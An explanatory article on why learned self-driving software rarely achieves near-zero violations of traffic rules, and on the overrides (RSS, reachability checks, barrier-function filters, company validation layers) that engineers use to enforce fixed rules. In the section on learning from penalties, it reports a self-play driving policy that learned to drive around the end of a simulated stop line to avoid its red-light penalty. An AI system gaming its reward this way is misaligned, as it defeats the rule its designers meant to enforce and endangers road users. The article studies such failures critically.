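Rare scenes also make training noisy. Liu and Feng (2022), in *"Curse of Rarity" for Autonomous Vehicles*, consider a safety problem for which only one scene in a million is relevant. The software estimates how to adjust the network by averaging over a sample of scenes. The other 999,999 contribute nothing on average, but they add random variation. Under a simplifying assumption, the variance of the estimate is at least a million times what it would be if the software ignored them. But somebody first has to work out which scenes matter. Liu and Feng point out that crashes alone aren't enough, because the network also needs near misses.

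### What human driving leaves out

Log loss is lowest when the network's probabilities match the frequencies in the data, so if one recorded driver in 1,000 crosses the solid line, the loss is lowest when the network gives crossing a probability of 0.1 percent. If developers delete the illegal crossings, the network has to learn the prohibition from their absence.

A network trained to imitate human drivers can have trouble learning not to cross a solid line, because drivers usually stay in their lane when the line is broken too. The network can match them almost perfectly without learning to distinguish solid lines from broken ones.

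*LaWanle* (Gao, Gao and colleagues, 2026) reports a network that ignored an input in this way. WA-JEPA, a recent learned driver, receives a command to turn left, turn right or go straight. At T-junctions, switching the command from left to right moved the end of its planned path by less than one degree. With the command set to straight, its plan still followed the recorded turn in 279 of 300 test scenes. In its training data, the car's recent motion already showed 78 percent of turns and the camera images usually revealed the rest, so the network never needed the command in training and hardly used it. A network could presumably treat the type of a lane line the same way.

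Human recordings also contain few near-violations, so they don't show how to recover from one. A small error puts the car somewhere no human driver in the data was, and the next error may be larger. Gao and colleagues demonstrated this on 269 turns in three simulators that reconstruct real streets. For turns that a learned driver could complete, they rotated the car by 4 degrees at the entrance to the junction. Between about a fifth and a third of those turns then failed, depending on the driver. Moving the car 5 centimetres sideways had almost no effect.

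### Learning from penalties

In reinforcement learning, a large enough reward can outweigh the penalty for crossing a solid line. *TerraZero* (2026) describes a large training simulator that reduces a car's reward for driving the wrong way along a lane but never removes the option. Reinforcement learning also needs some randomness, because a policy learns what an action leads to by trying it.

Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026), in *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, trained a policy on a map of Tartu, Estonia, by letting many copies of it drive among each other. A car gained 0.25 points for each waypoint it reached and lost up to 1 point for crossing a stop line at a red light. The full penalty cancelled the reward for four waypoints, or about 20 seconds of driving, while no red light lasted more than ten seconds, so a car scored better by waiting. But the simulator drew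 each stop line only across the lane entering the junction, and the policy learned to swing into the oncoming lane and drive around the end of the line.

They then ran the policy in CARLA, a driving simulator, and reviewed 110 of its red-light violations. About 16 percent were detours of this kind. In the rest, the car had already passed the stop line when the light changed. CARLA counts this as a violation, but the training simulator does not.

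The penalty for hitting the edge of the road varied between cars, from 0 to 1 before an adjustment for speed. Cars with a very low penalty hit the edge more often, but raising the penalty above 0.25 made no difference. Sisask and colleagues suspect that a car has little to gain from hitting the edge anyway. If so, the remaining contacts are mistakes that a higher penalty doesn't prevent.

The policy mostly failed to learn rules that carried no penalty. It was not penalised, for example, for crossing a give-way line without yielding. In 63 scenes where two cars would have met at a junction, the car on the main road gave way to the car behind the line 59 percent of the time. When Sisask and colleagues hid the lines from the policy, its yielding changed in only one scene.

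Another approach, constrained reinforcement learning, maximises the reward while keeping the average number of violations below a limit. If the limit is 0.01 illegal crossings per trip, a policy that crosses illegally once in 100 trips meets it. A limit of zero would in principle rule out all violations, because the number of violations can't be negative and so averages zero only if it is always zero. But the software estimates the average from a sample. Suppose the policy crosses illegally on one trip in 100,000 and each training step uses 1,000 trips. About 99 percent of the steps will contain no violation, so the software will measure an average of zero and have nothing to correct in those steps.

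The label "hard constraint" can also be misleading. In *A Differentiable Constraint-Aware Motion Planning Module for Unsupervised Trajectory Optimization*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues list lane boundaries as hard constraints but enforce them with a smooth penalty and adjust its weight during training. A network trained this way can still output a trajectory that crosses the boundary.

### Taking the most likely action

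The simplest defence is to always take the top-ranked trajectory, which never crosses in that scene. If the car instead picked at random ten times a second, with a 1 in 22,000 probability of crossing each time, it would choose to cross about every 37 minutes.

A network that gives crossing an average probability of 0.1 percent may give it 0.1 percent in every scene, or almost zero in 999 scenes and almost 100 percent in the thousandth. If the car always takes the most probable action, it never crosses in the first case but still crosses in the thousandth scene in the second. Training would normally correct such a large error, but only if the training data include scenes like that one.

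Bahari, Saadatnejad and colleagues (2021) looked for such scenes in *Vehicle trajectory prediction works, but not everywhere*. They used recorded traffic from Pittsburgh and Miami to test three networks that predict a vehicle's path over the next three seconds. They bent the road ahead into a curve, a double curve or a ripple, and slowed the vehicle where necessary so that a real one could have followed the road. For each scene, they searched for the bend that put the most predicted points off the road.

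| Share of scenes with an off-road prediction | Original road | Altered road |
|---|---|---|
| LaneGCN | 1% | 66% |
| WIMP | 1% | 63% |
| DATF | 2% | 82% |
| Rule-based model that follows the lane centre | 0% | 0% |

LaneGCN gives each predicted path a probability, and Bahari and colleagues judged it only on the most likely one. In two-thirds of the altered scenes, following that path would have taken the vehicle off the road. The other two networks don't rank their paths, so the researchers judged them on the path closest to the one the vehicle actually took.

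The search picked the worst bend for each scene, so these percentages don't measure how often the networks fail on real roads. But Bahari and colleagues also searched maps of New York, Paris, Hong Kong and New Mexico for similar roads, and found real places where the predictions left the road. *Stay on Track* (2023) attributes the failures to the networks' heavy reliance on how the vehicle has been moving, which works on a straight road or halfway round a bend but misleads them when a turn lies ahead and the vehicle hasn't started to turn.

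Training on the altered scenes cut LaneGCN's off-road rate by about 30 percent. Adding a training penalty for leaving the road has also only partly reduced the problem in newer networks. In *A Multi-Loss Strategy for Vehicle Trajectory Prediction* (2024), the penalty lowered one network's off-road score in altered scenes from 8.89 to 7.41. Without the penalty, that network scored 2.73 on the original roads.

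### Recent tests of rule-following

Those studies compared predictions with a map. In a closed-loop test, the software drives a simulated car, so its errors affect the situations it faces next. *TrafficSignBench* (Smirnova, Zinkovich and colleagues, 2026) is a closed-loop test built around 34 traffic signs, with 5,800 scenes on maps of real streets in Moscow. The researchers designed the scenes so that the car had to make a real choice. For example, a no-entry sign might close the shortest route to the destination while a longer legal route stayed open.

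Eight standard planners obeyed the sign and reached the destination in only 2.9 to 9.0 percent of scenes. They received no information about the signs or their rules, so this mainly shows that a planner doesn't learn sign rules by learning to avoid collisions and make progress.

Smirnova and colleagues then retrained one of them, PlanT-2, on about 29,000 demonstrations, all of which obeyed the sign. They gave extra weight to the moments when the sign mattered, and they gave the planner each sign's type directly, so it couldn't misread one. Its score rose from 5.9 to 72.3 percent. In most of the remaining failures, the car obeyed the sign but crashed, left the road or got stuck. The planner still broke the sign's rule in 198 of the 5,800 scenes, or 3.4 percent, although its new training data contained no violations. At crosswalks and roundabouts, it broke the rule about 19 percent of the time.

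Even with hand-written constraints added, such as hard braking before a stop line, the standard planners broke the rule in 1.6 to 5.7 percent of scenes. Restricting single actions evidently doesn't guarantee that the car will follow the rule over a whole manoeuvre.

Learned drivers that work from camera images can do much worse. In one of the simulators that Gao and colleagues used, six such drivers ran between 32 and 59 percent of the red lights they met. Each driver had only one run, with roughly 60 lights, so the ranking is unreliable, but even the best driver ran 18 of 57. Gao and colleagues didn't count the red lights run by a seventh driver, Alpamayo 1.5, which writes a sentence of reasoning before each plan. They found that its plan kept the car's current speed whether the sentence was about driving on or about stopping or yielding.

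Dagda, Asodia and colleagues (2026), in *Competent Autonomous Driving Through Fine-Tuning Vision–Language–Action Models with Symbolic Traffic Rules*, used written traffic rules to reward or penalise a network's actions during reinforcement learning. On recorded simulator data, the network went from passing 92.9 percent of rule checks to passing 97.6 percent, which cut failures by two-thirds, to about one check in 42.

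Learned drivers perform worse when several rules apply at once. *DriveCombo* (2026) reports that the driving score of one learned driver, UniAD, fell from 45.81 to 27.59 out of 100 on 15 short routes that combined rules.

These tests all mostly cover difficult moments, so a car on an ordinary street would break fewer rules per mile. But even after training aimed at the rules, failure rates were a few percent, far above one in a million.

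### Forcing the probability to zero

Masking is the most direct remedy. Before the softmax, the software replaces the score of each forbidden option with minus infinity. Those options then have a probability of exactly zero, and the probabilities of the remaining options sum to one. The software still has to recognise when the rule applies.

Masking the network's top choice leaves the car to choose among options the network ranked lower. Suppose, in an unfamiliar scene, the network gives crossing the line 99 percent, mounting the pavement 0.9 percent and waiting 0.1 percent. With crossing masked, mounting the pavement rises to 90 percent. Training does very little to correct the order of such unlikely options. If the mask removes every option, softmax divides zero by zero, so the car needs a fallback.

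A mask also blocks only the actions it is defined to forbid. If Sisask and colleagues had masked crossing the stop line at red instead of penalising it, their policy could still have driven around the end of the line.

Another limit is how far ahead the planner looks. In *Predictive Traffic Rule Compliance using Reinforcement Learning*, Huang, Mair and colleagues (2025) describe a car overtaking a long lorry as it approaches a no-overtaking sign. If the planner looks two seconds ahead, every trajectory is legal until the sign comes within range, and by then the car may have no room to move back. A mask that removes only trajectories with a violation inside those two seconds will not prevent this. The researchers trained a network to predict violations further ahead and used its output as the planner's cost, so the distant rule is again a penalty to be traded off rather than a fixed prohibition.

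Engineers can also add a constraint layer, a final step that converts the network's output into a permitted one. A common method is projection, which picks the permitted output closest to the original. Giunchiglia, Stoian and colleagues (2022), in *ROAD-R*, compared this with training on the rules. They wrote 243 logical requirements for a dataset of driving videos, including one that a traffic light can't be red and green at once. Six networks that label the objects in the videos broke at least one requirement in more than 90 percent of their predictions. Some of these violations were probably due to missing labels, since a prediction with no labels breaks two requirements. But every network also labeled some traffic lights as both red and green.

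Giunchiglia and colleagues added a training penalty for broken requirements. It improved the accuracy of most of the networks but barely reduced the violations, even when they made it 100 times stronger. A constraint layer removed all the violations, and the correction took at most about a thousandth of a second. Accuracy fell slightly when the layer changed as few labels as possible, but stayed the same or rose slightly when the layer was set to change less reliable labels first.

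Such a layer guarantees only that the labels are consistent. If a network labels a red light as both red and green, the layer may keep the green label.

When the output is a trajectory, the nearest permitted one can be bad. If the network's path crosses the line by half a metre to clear the van, the nearest path that doesn't cross the line may scrape the van. The layer therefore must also rule out collisions, and the permitted trajectories may then fall into separate groups, such as stopping behind the van and squeezing past it. A solver that starts from the network's path can end up in the wrong group.

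*DRIVE* (Geng, Li and colleagues, 2025) uses recorded human driving to learn a limit on how unusual each small movement of the car may be, and a separate optimiser then plans within that limit. The paper reports violations of the learned limit in 0.0 percent of cases. This shows that the optimiser stays within the limit, but the car could still break the law, because a limit learned from drivers who often crossed solid lines would allow the car to cross them too.

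Other methods only reduce the probability of forbidden actions. In *Learning Soft Driving Constraints from Vectorized Scene Embeddings while Imitating Expert Trajectories*, Saeidi Mobarakeh, Khamidehi and colleagues (2024) multiply each trajectory's softmax weight by a learned factor that is close to 1 for acceptable trajectories and close to 0 for bad ones. Adding factors for collisions, leaving the road and getting stuck reduced the share of simulated trajectories that left the road from 0.3–0.4 percent to 0.0 percent, after rounding. But the cars still collided in about a quarter of the scenarios.

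The function that produces the factor never reaches exactly zero, so a high enough score can outweigh a small factor. Suppose a forbidden trajectory has a factor of 0.001 and a permitted one has 0.99, but the forbidden one scores 10 points higher. The forbidden trajectory's relative weight is then 0.001 × e^10, or about 22, compared with 0.99 for the permitted one.

Guided sampling also leaves forbidden actions a small probability. Diffusion planners generate a trajectory by starting from random noise and refining it in steps. At each step, engineers can push the trajectory away from breaking a rule. Ideally, this multiplies the probability of each trajectory by e^(−λv), where v is how badly it breaks the rule and λ is the strength of the push. With λ at 10 and v at 1, a crossing becomes about 22,000 times less likely relative to a lawful trajectory. A stronger push lowers its probability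 further but can distort the trajectory.

The planner can also generate 100 trajectories and discard those that cross, which works as long as at least one remains. If each independently has a 99 percent chance of crossing, all 100 will cross about 37 percent of the time.

### Scores that multiply by zero

NAVSIM, a widely used test, scores a four-second plan for a recorded scene. *PlanWAM* (2026) gives the formula for its first version:

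score = NC × DAC × (5·TTC + 5·EP + 2·C) / 12

NC is zero for a serious at-fault collision, and DAC is zero if any part of the car leaves the drivable area. If either is zero, the whole score is zero, so progress cannot make up for leaving the road. The terms in brackets measure progress, comfort and the time left before a possible collision. The second version adds factors for driving direction and red lights. If a planner calculates this score for each candidate trajectory and picks the highest, a zero works like a ban as long as at least one candidate scores above zero.

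But someone has to decide which actions score zero. According to *CodeWAM* (2026), the second version checks how far the car travels in an oncoming lane, outside junctions, within one second. Less than 2 metres leaves the score unchanged, 2 to 6 metres halves it, and 6 metres or more makes it zero. A car that drives on the wrong side of the road at under 7 kilometres an hour is therefore not penalised on this factor. No factor depends on whether the centre line is solid or broken. The second version also waives any penalty that the human driver in the recording would have received. This is sensible when the human went around a double-parked van, but it also excuses a learned driver for running a red light that the human ran.

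A car on the road has to estimate these factors. Some learned drivers use a network trained to predict the scores, then pick the trajectory with the highest predicted score. The zeros are then estimates too, and like the network's other outputs, they can be wrong in unfamiliar scenes.

The final NAVSIM score is an average across scenes, so rare violations barely change it. The test set has 12,146 scenes, according to *Beyond a Single Human Demonstration* (2026). One more red-light violation lowers the average by less than a hundredth of a point out of 100.

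NAVSIM also starts from positions at or near those the human driver reached, so it hardly tests what happens after the car's own mistakes. On its turn scenes, four of the learned drivers that Gao and colleagues tested produced successful plans 86 to 95 percent of the time. When the same four drove through turns in the closed-loop simulators, they passed 9 to 68 percent of the time, even though this test ignored red lights and lane markings.

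### Three million encounters

Even a realistic test can miss a rare violation if it includes too few encounters with situations where the rule applies. If a car breaks the rule with probability p in each encounter, the chance of n clean encounters in a row is (1 − p)^n. This falls to 5 percent when n is about 3/p, because the natural logarithm of 20 is about 3. So after n encounters without a failure, an engineer can be 95 percent confident that the failure rate is below 3/n, a result statisticians call the rule of three. Showing a rate below one in a million takes 3 million clean encounters, and if the car fails once along the way, the total needed rises to about 4.7 million.

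Current tests are far smaller. Bench2Drive, which *Comfortably Stuck* (2026) calls the default closed-loop test for end-to-end driving, has 220 routes.

| Test | Size | Failure rate that a perfect result would rule out |
|---|---|---|
| Bench2Drive | 220 routes | Above 1 in 73 |
| TrafficSignBench | 5,800 scenes | Above 1 in 1,900 |
| NAVSIM | 12,146 scenes | Above 1 in 4,000 |

Even these figures are too optimistic, because they are right only if the scenes are independent and the rule in question applies in every scene. But the 5,800 scenes in TrafficSignBench are ten variations on each of 580 maps, and most NAVSIM scenes presumably contain no red light.

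Road testing doesn't solve the problem either. A fleet that meets 500 stopped vans a day would need more than 16 years to meet 3 million, and a software update that changes how the cars drive would restart the count.

Rare-event simulation reduces the number of tests needed. Suppose engineers know that the car crosses illegally only when worn markings and low sun coincide, and that these conditions occur together in 1 encounter in 10,000. To keep the overall rate below one in a million, the car must cross illegally in fewer than 1 in 100 of those encounters, and 300 clean tests are enough to show that. Importance sampling, a more general method, makes dangerous conditions more common in the simulator and corrects for this by giving each failure less weight.

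The reduction in tests depends on both assumptions. If the conditions occur in 1 encounter in 1,000, the same 300 tests establish only that the rate is below one in 100,000. The tests also can't detect failures in situations that nobody thought of. Liu and Feng add that importance sampling can become exponentially less precise as the number of variables grows, so most such tests cover short stretches of driving with only a few other road users. Searching for failures, as Bahari and colleagues did, can reveal situations that nobody had considered, but it doesn't measure how often they occur.

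The simulated traffic must also be realistic, including how often other drivers do something dangerous. Liu and Feng give one in a million as an example of how rare such behaviour can be, so a small error in the simulator can change the result completely. Some traffic simulators now learn from recordings of real vehicles, so they have the same trouble with rare prohibitions as learned drivers. *Systematic Benchmarking of SUMO Against Data-Driven Traffic Simulators* (2025) shows a run from one such simulator, TrafficBots, in which a car leaves a side road without stopping at the stop sign or giving way. Another car in the same run veers off the road and is still off it 20 seconds later.

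## How do engineers make a fixed rule override the driving software?

Engineers can enforce a rule with an override, a separate check that can reject or replace the planner's trajectory, instead of running millions of tests to show that a learned planner obeys the rule. They can then concentrate on testing the override, which is usually much smaller than the planner. An override can also stay in place when engineers change planners, unlike a mask or a constraint layer inside a neural network.

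### What every override needs

Every override needs a condition to check, the authority to overrule the planner, a safe action to fall back on, and a way to settle conflicts between rules. Any of these can fail, even in the case of the car behind the stopped van.

The condition might be that no part of the car may cross a line that the software has labelled solid. To check this, the override needs the line's position and type, and even a well-written condition fails if those inputs are wrong. Bagnell (2024), in *AI Alignment*, a post for the self-driving truck company Aurora, explains that engineers can write a rule against leaving the roadway only if the software has a meaningful representation of "roadway". A plain end-to-end network may have none, so the override would need its own perception system. A condition can also be too narrow. A ban on crossing the stop line at a red light doesn't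 stop a car from driving around the end of the line, as Sisask and colleagues' simulated cars did.

For a fixed rule to override the driving software, the safety check's rejection of a trajectory must be final. If a rejection only lowers the trajectory's score, the software can still trade the rule against other goals. The check also has to finish in time. Gruber and Althoff, in *Anytime Safety Verification of Autonomous Vehicles*, note that its computing time varies a lot with the number of road users nearby. Their method first produces a quick, cautious answer from a coarse model, then refines it for as long as time remains. Without such a method, engineers have to choose what the car does when a check is late. If they let the trajectory through, the override protects people least at the busiest junctions, where checks are most likely to be late.

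The fallback is easy when the car is waiting behind the van, because it can simply stay there. But if the car is halfway past the van when the software corrects its reading of the line from broken to solid, stopping at once would leave it in the oncoming lane. And if the car starts planning an escape only after a rejection, there may be no escape left.

Two rules can conflict. One may require the car to brake for a pedestrian, while another forbids hard braking because a lorry is close behind. If both rules are absolute, every trajectory breaks at least one of them. Engineers can rank the rules in advance, or define them so that they never conflict.

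### How much distance is enough?

Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017) took the second route in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*. They work at Mobileye, which makes driver-assistance and self-driving systems. Their model, Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), is meant to ensure that the car never causes a crash. It doesn't guarantee that the car will never be in one, because a car with traffic on all sides can't prevent somebody from driving into it.

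RSS turns five common-sense rules into mathematics. Drivers shouldn't hit the vehicle in front, cut in recklessly, or insist on right of way when others don't yield it. They should take care where they can't see well, and must avoid a crash if they can do so without causing another. None of these rules covers solid lines, so a car could follow RSS and still cross one illegally.

The simplest part is the following distance. For two cars travelling in the same direction, the smallest safe gap is

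d = v_r·ρ + ½·a·ρ² + (v_r + a·ρ)² / (2·b_r) − v_f² / (2·b_f),

or zero if the result is negative. Here v_r and v_f are the speeds of the rear and front cars, and ρ is the rear car's response time. The formula assumes the worst case, in which the front car brakes at its maximum, b_f, while the rear car accelerates at a until it responds. The rear car then brakes at b_r or harder.

Suppose both cars are doing 20 metres per second (72 kilometres an hour), the response time is 0.5 seconds, and the rear car could accelerate at 2 m/s². It then brakes at 4 m/s², while the front car brakes at 8 m/s². The terms are

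10 + 0.25 + 21²/8 − 20²/16 = 10 + 0.25 + 55.1 − 25 ≈ 40.4 metres.

The rear car travels about 65 metres before it stops and the front car travels 25, so the gap has to cover the difference.

Under RSS, a gap that is too small counts as dangerous and requires a "proper response". During the first half-second, the rear car may do anything except accelerate at more than 2 m/s². After that it must brake at 4 m/s² or more until the gap is safe again. If it has already stopped, it must not set off. The proof is that a gap has to become unsafe before it can shrink to nothing, and at that moment the rear car still has just enough room to stop.

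RSS also specifies how to combine rules. The software considers each nearby vehicle separately and works out the highest acceleration that the rule for that vehicle allows. It then applies the lowest of these limits, which satisfies all the rules. This works because the rules never require a car to speed up. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues note that a rule requiring a driver to accelerate away from somebody approaching fast from behind could contradict the duty to brake for the car in front. RSS therefore has no conflict in the example with the pedestrian and the lorry. The car brakes, and the lorry driver is responsible for keeping a safe gap, so the car isn't to blame if the driver fails to do so and the lorry hits it.

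The result depends heavily on the assumed numbers. If the front car can brake at 10 m/s² instead of 8, the safe gap is 45.4 metres, and a car following at 40.4 metres would hit the front car at about 23 kilometres an hour. Engineers could assume still harder braking, but at the extreme the car would have to treat every vehicle ahead as stationary and leave 65 metres. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues want regulators to set the values, because they determine what drivers may assume about each other.

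Response time matters just as much, since doubling it from half a second to one second raises the gap from 40 to 56.5 metres. *Extending Responsibility-Sensitive Safety for the Assessment of Offloaded Autonomous Driving Services* (2026) applies RSS to driving software that runs partly outside the car, where network delays would presumably lengthen the response time.

A different formula covers cars driving towards each other, as when the car pulls out around the van and faces oncoming traffic. It allows for both cars accelerating during the response time before they brake, and it requires the car on the wrong side of the road to brake harder. If both are travelling at 10 metres per second, with the same response time and acceleration as before, they need about 46 metres between them when the car on the wrong side brakes at 4 m/s² and the other at 3 m/s². That distance lets both cars stop,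 but it is too short for the car to pass the van and return to its lane.

*Slow Down, Move Over* (2023), a formal verification of RSS, proves that both distances are safe in its mathematical model if the cars respond as prescribed. It analyses the two situations separately and assumes that a car must stop completely and change gear before reversing direction. Such a proof rules out mistakes in the formula, but it can't show that the brakes will deliver 4 m/s² on a wet road.

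The response that RSS prescribes is also not always the best one. *Feasible Action Space Reduction for Quantifying Causal Responsibility in Continuous Spatial Interactions* (2025) argues that RSS can assign responsibility wrongly when a vehicle helps other people by departing from the proper response. One example might be a driver who speeds up to give a skidding lorry room to stop.

### Checking every lawful future

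Another family of overrides calculates where everybody else could be. Pek and colleagues presented one in *Using online verification to prevent autonomous vehicles from causing accidents* (2020). Their goal is "legal safety", meaning that the car never causes a crash as long as other road users do only what the traffic rules allow. Pek and Althoff, in *Fail-safe Motion Planning for Online Verification of Autonomous Vehicles Using Convex Optimization*, describe what happens in each planning cycle:

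1. The ordinary planner proposes a trajectory, based on what other road users will most likely do.
2. The checker calculates every place that each of them could lawfully reach at each future moment. This is the set of possible futures.
3. It finds the last point on the proposed trajectory from which the car could still avoid all of those places. From there it plans a fail-safe manoeuvre, either braking or swerving, that ends in a state the car can keep up safely for as long as necessary, such as standing still in a suitable spot.
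4. If this succeeds, the car may follow the proposed trajectory up to that point, and it stores the fail-safe manoeuvre.

Normally the car verifies a new trajectory before it reaches the last safe point, so it never uses the stored fail-safe manoeuvre. If a new trajectory fails the check, the car continues on the old one and, if necessary, performs the stored manoeuvre. The car starts from a standstill, which is safe, and always has a verified plan to fall back on.

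The main difficulty is that the range of positions a car could reach grows quickly with time. A car travelling at 10 metres per second that can brake or accelerate at 5 m/s² could be anywhere along a 5-metre stretch of road after one second, and anywhere along a 20-metre stretch after two. A checker that looks far ahead will therefore reject many harmless plans.

Gentler fallback braking makes the car drive more cautiously. *Tackling Occlusions & Limited Sensor Range with Set-based Safety Verification* (2018) explains that the checker has to look ahead until the car has reached a safe state, which takes longer with gentle braking. From 50 kilometres an hour, stopping takes about 7 seconds at 2 m/s² and 3.5 seconds at 4 m/s². The paper uses 4 m/s² as a compromise between jolting the passengers and driving too cautiously.

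Pek and Althoff tested their override in 127 experiments with a BMW 7 Series, and the car avoided a collision in every one. In some, they deliberately gave the car a bad planner that aimed for random speeds, weaved from side to side and ignored obstacles. The planner accelerated the BMW to about 10 metres per second towards a foam car, and the override stopped it just in front of the obstacle. In another experiment, a simulated vehicle cut in and braked hard, and the BMW swerved onto the shoulder. When a pedestrian, represented by a foam dummy with simulated movements, entered the lane too late for the BMW to stop in time, the BMW swerved into the lane on its left and then stopped.

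One override can block another. In the last manoeuvre, if the lane had been on the far side of a solid line, a separate check that banned crossing the line would have rejected the only escape.

The experiments used staged hazards, so Pek and Althoff also measured how often the override would interfere in ordinary traffic. They recorded a human driver on a 17-kilometre route near Munich and afterwards ran the checks on the driver's actions as if a planner had chosen them. They made four trips of about 23 minutes each and reported the one with the most interventions. The override approved 6,056 of 6,157 checks and would have intervened in the other 101, or 1.64 percent. Their percentages work out to these counts:

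| Reason for intervening | Checks | Justified? |
|---|---|---|
| Driver too close to the vehicle ahead | 26 | Yes |
| High uncertainty about the surroundings | 18 | Yes |
| Pedestrian suddenly entered the road | 3 | Yes |
| Right-of-way rules missing from the software | 33 | No |
| Solver failed to find an existing manoeuvre | 14 | No |
| Vehicle ahead drove off the mapped road into a parking area | 7 | No |

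The car ran more than four checks a second, so many of these belong to the same few incidents. The seven in the last row all came from one incident. The longest unjustified intervention lasted 1.75 seconds and would have slowed the car by about 30 percent, which passengers might hardly have noticed. Still, more than half of the interventions were mistakes, most of them because nobody had yet written the relevant rules.

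On average, predicting the possible futures took 20 milliseconds and planning the fail-safe manoeuvre took 16, fast enough for a car that replans 20 times a second. Later work applies the same kind of check to much less predictable planners. *SanDRA* (2025) lets a large language model suggest driving decisions, verifies those decisions against the possible futures, and computes fail-safe manoeuvres in parallel.

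The guarantee can fail when other road users break traffic rules. Pek and Althoff criticise RSS for assuming that others will follow common-sense rules, but their own method assumes that others will obey the law. It can adjust its predictions when someone visibly breaks the law. They argue that if a crash still happens, the company can prove that another road user broke a rule. That proof may help the company defend itself in court, but it does not protect the passengers.

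### The smallest correction

RSS limits the car's acceleration, and a reachability check accepts or rejects a whole plan. A safety filter based on a control barrier function instead changes the planner's latest command as little as possible.

Engineers first choose a barrier function, h, which is positive when the car is safe and zero at the limit. For the solid line, h could be the distance in metres between the car's left wheels and the line. Many times a second, the filter then solves this problem:

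minimise (u − u_planner)²
subject to dh/dt ≥ −γ·h, with u within the car's physical limits.

Here u is the command the car will carry out, dh/dt is how fast h changes under that command, and γ determines how quickly the car may approach the limit. Suppose u is the car's sideways speed towards the line and γ is 1 per second. When the car is half a metre from the line, it may move towards it at no more than 0.5 metres per second, and at 10 centimetres the limit is 0.1 metres per second. The car can therefore keep moving closer to the line but never crosses it. If the planner commands 0.3 metres per second at half a metre, the filter leaves the command unchanged, but if it commands 0.8, the filter reduces it to 0.5.

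*Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation* (2026) lists three premises behind the guarantee. The barrier function must be valid for the commands the machine can carry out. The problem must have a solution at every step. The states that count as safe must exclude failures, such as a position that overlaps an obstacle.

The second premise fails when rules conflict. Suppose a child is standing at the right-hand edge of the lane, and a second barrier function requires the car to move left at 0.7 metres per second or more. The rule for the line allows at most 0.5. No sideways speed satisfies both, so the problem has no solution and the filter returns no command. A filter that also controls the brakes has more options, but there may still be none that satisfies every rule. Xiao and colleagues warn that these problems easily become unsolvable once engineers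 add limits on the controls. When that happens, their planner relaxes the least important rules first.

A filter can also fail without any sign of trouble when the first premise is false. Suppose the car is approaching the stopped van at 10 metres per second, and h is the distance to the van minus the 12.5 metres the car needs to stop when braking at 4 m/s². On a wet road the car can brake at only 3 m/s², so it needs 16.7 metres. At 16 metres it can no longer stop in time, but the filter still finds a solution and, with γ at 1, requires braking of only 2.6 m/s².

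When no control can satisfy every constraint, many engineers turn the barrier into a soft constraint, which can be violated at a penalty. *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation* does this in its own filters and keeps only the limits on the controls hard. As with the TORC planner's squared penalty, a small violation generally remains however large the weight. The rule is again weighed against other goals, and the violation can grow as the planner requests controls further from what the rule allows.

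*Safeguarding Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Connected and Automated Vehicles* (2026) describes a filter that enforces a hard constraint and has a backup command. The filter looks for a command close to the planner's and checks it exactly against every condition. If the command fails, the filter tries to repair it. If the repair fails, it switches to the backup, which the paper proves will always pass. This is better than an unchecked emergency stop, but it requires a backup that is safe from every state the vehicle can reach.

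Some filters have no such guarantee. *Barrier-Based Safety Filtering for Quadrotor Flight in Cluttered Environments Under Acceleration Limits* (2026) simulates a small drone flying among obstacles. When no acceleration within the drone's limits satisfies every condition, a fallback determines what the drone does, but the proof of safety no longer applies. Engineers can use a simple formula to check whether a suitable acceleration exists when there is one obstacle. For several obstacles, the paper suggests a quick test before the main calculation.

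It is better to know in advance where the filter will work. In *Feasibility and Explicit Safety Filters for Control Barrier Functions in Linear Systems*, Mousavi, Cohen and colleagues (2026) identify regions where the filter is guaranteed to have a solution at every step. They illustrate the method with an aircraft and a point mass that responds directly to acceleration. Their results apply to linear systems, which don't include a car that steers and brakes at the same time. Together, this work and the drone simulations provide much weaker evidence than Pek and Althoff's drives in a real car.

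### What the companies describe

Several companies that build self-driving vehicles say they combine learned driving software with fixed rules, but they put the rules in different parts of the system and publish few details.

Aurora calls its fixed rules "invariants". Urmson (2024), in *Aurora's Verifiable AI Approach to Self-Driving*, gives stopping at red lights as an example. Many times a second, the software generates a wide range of possible behaviours, ranks them and follows the best one. According to Bagnell, the list contains only behaviours a truck can physically carry out. A reward function learned from expert human drivers does most of the ranking, and the more complex invariants also apply during ranking. One forbids the truck from causing a new collision to avoid an expected one. Bagnell thinks invariants help most in situations too rare for the training data, such as a vehicle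 coming the wrong way down a motorway.

Neither post lists all the invariants or explains what the truck does if every option breaks one. They also don't specify whether a violation removes an option or only lowers its rank.

Waymo puts its check after the planner. In December 2025 it described a separate "validation layer" in the car that verifies the trajectories its generative model produces. The driving model also outputs objects and a map of the road in a structured form, which Waymo says makes the validation possible. In August 2026 Srikanth Thirumalai, who leads Waymo's onboard software, said the layer is itself "AI-based". It uses techniques such as reinforcement learning, and Waymo calls it a "hard backstop".

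It isn't obvious how those descriptions fit together. A check that compares a path with a stored line gives the same answer every time, but a learned check can make its own mistakes, especially in unfamiliar scenes. Waymo doesn't say which parts of the layer are learned or whether a learned part can approve a trajectory that breaks a written rule. It also doesn't explain what the car does after the layer rejects a trajectory.

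The August post also calls the layer independent, but the 2025 post lists "signals for trajectory validation" among the outputs of the model that generates the trajectories. If the layer and the model depend on the same reading of the scene, both could fail when that reading misses a school bus. Waymo may well have separate safeguards against this, but it hasn't described them.

Mobileye still uses RSS. Mobileye's *Compound AI* (2025) says that the model contains core safety principles that "don't need to be learned", alongside networks for sensing, planning and control. The company has since announced a slower layer that interprets the social context of a scene. This layer never steers or brakes, as Schwiger (2026) reported in *Mobileye Develops a “Social Intelligence” Layer for Autonomous Driving Systems*. It can make the planner more cautious or discourage it from overtaking, but it can't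 override it. Amnon Shashua, the chief executive and a co-author of RSS, says the layer isn't safety-critical. *Compound AI* doesn't give the braking and response times that Mobileye's cars assume, although those numbers determine how much protection RSS provides.

NVIDIA's driving software, first used in the Mercedes-Benz CLA, runs two complete driving systems side by side. A learned end-to-end system does most of the driving, and a classical system, according to NVIDIA, adds "safety guardrails". At a Japanese industry event in September 2026, a company representative said that each system generates a trajectory and an arbitration layer picks one in real time. Nikkei Business's *E2E自動運転サミット2026* (E2E Autonomous Driving Summit 2026), a sponsored report on the event, doesn't describe how the layer chooses. The classical system works as an override only if it can veto the learned system's trajectory.

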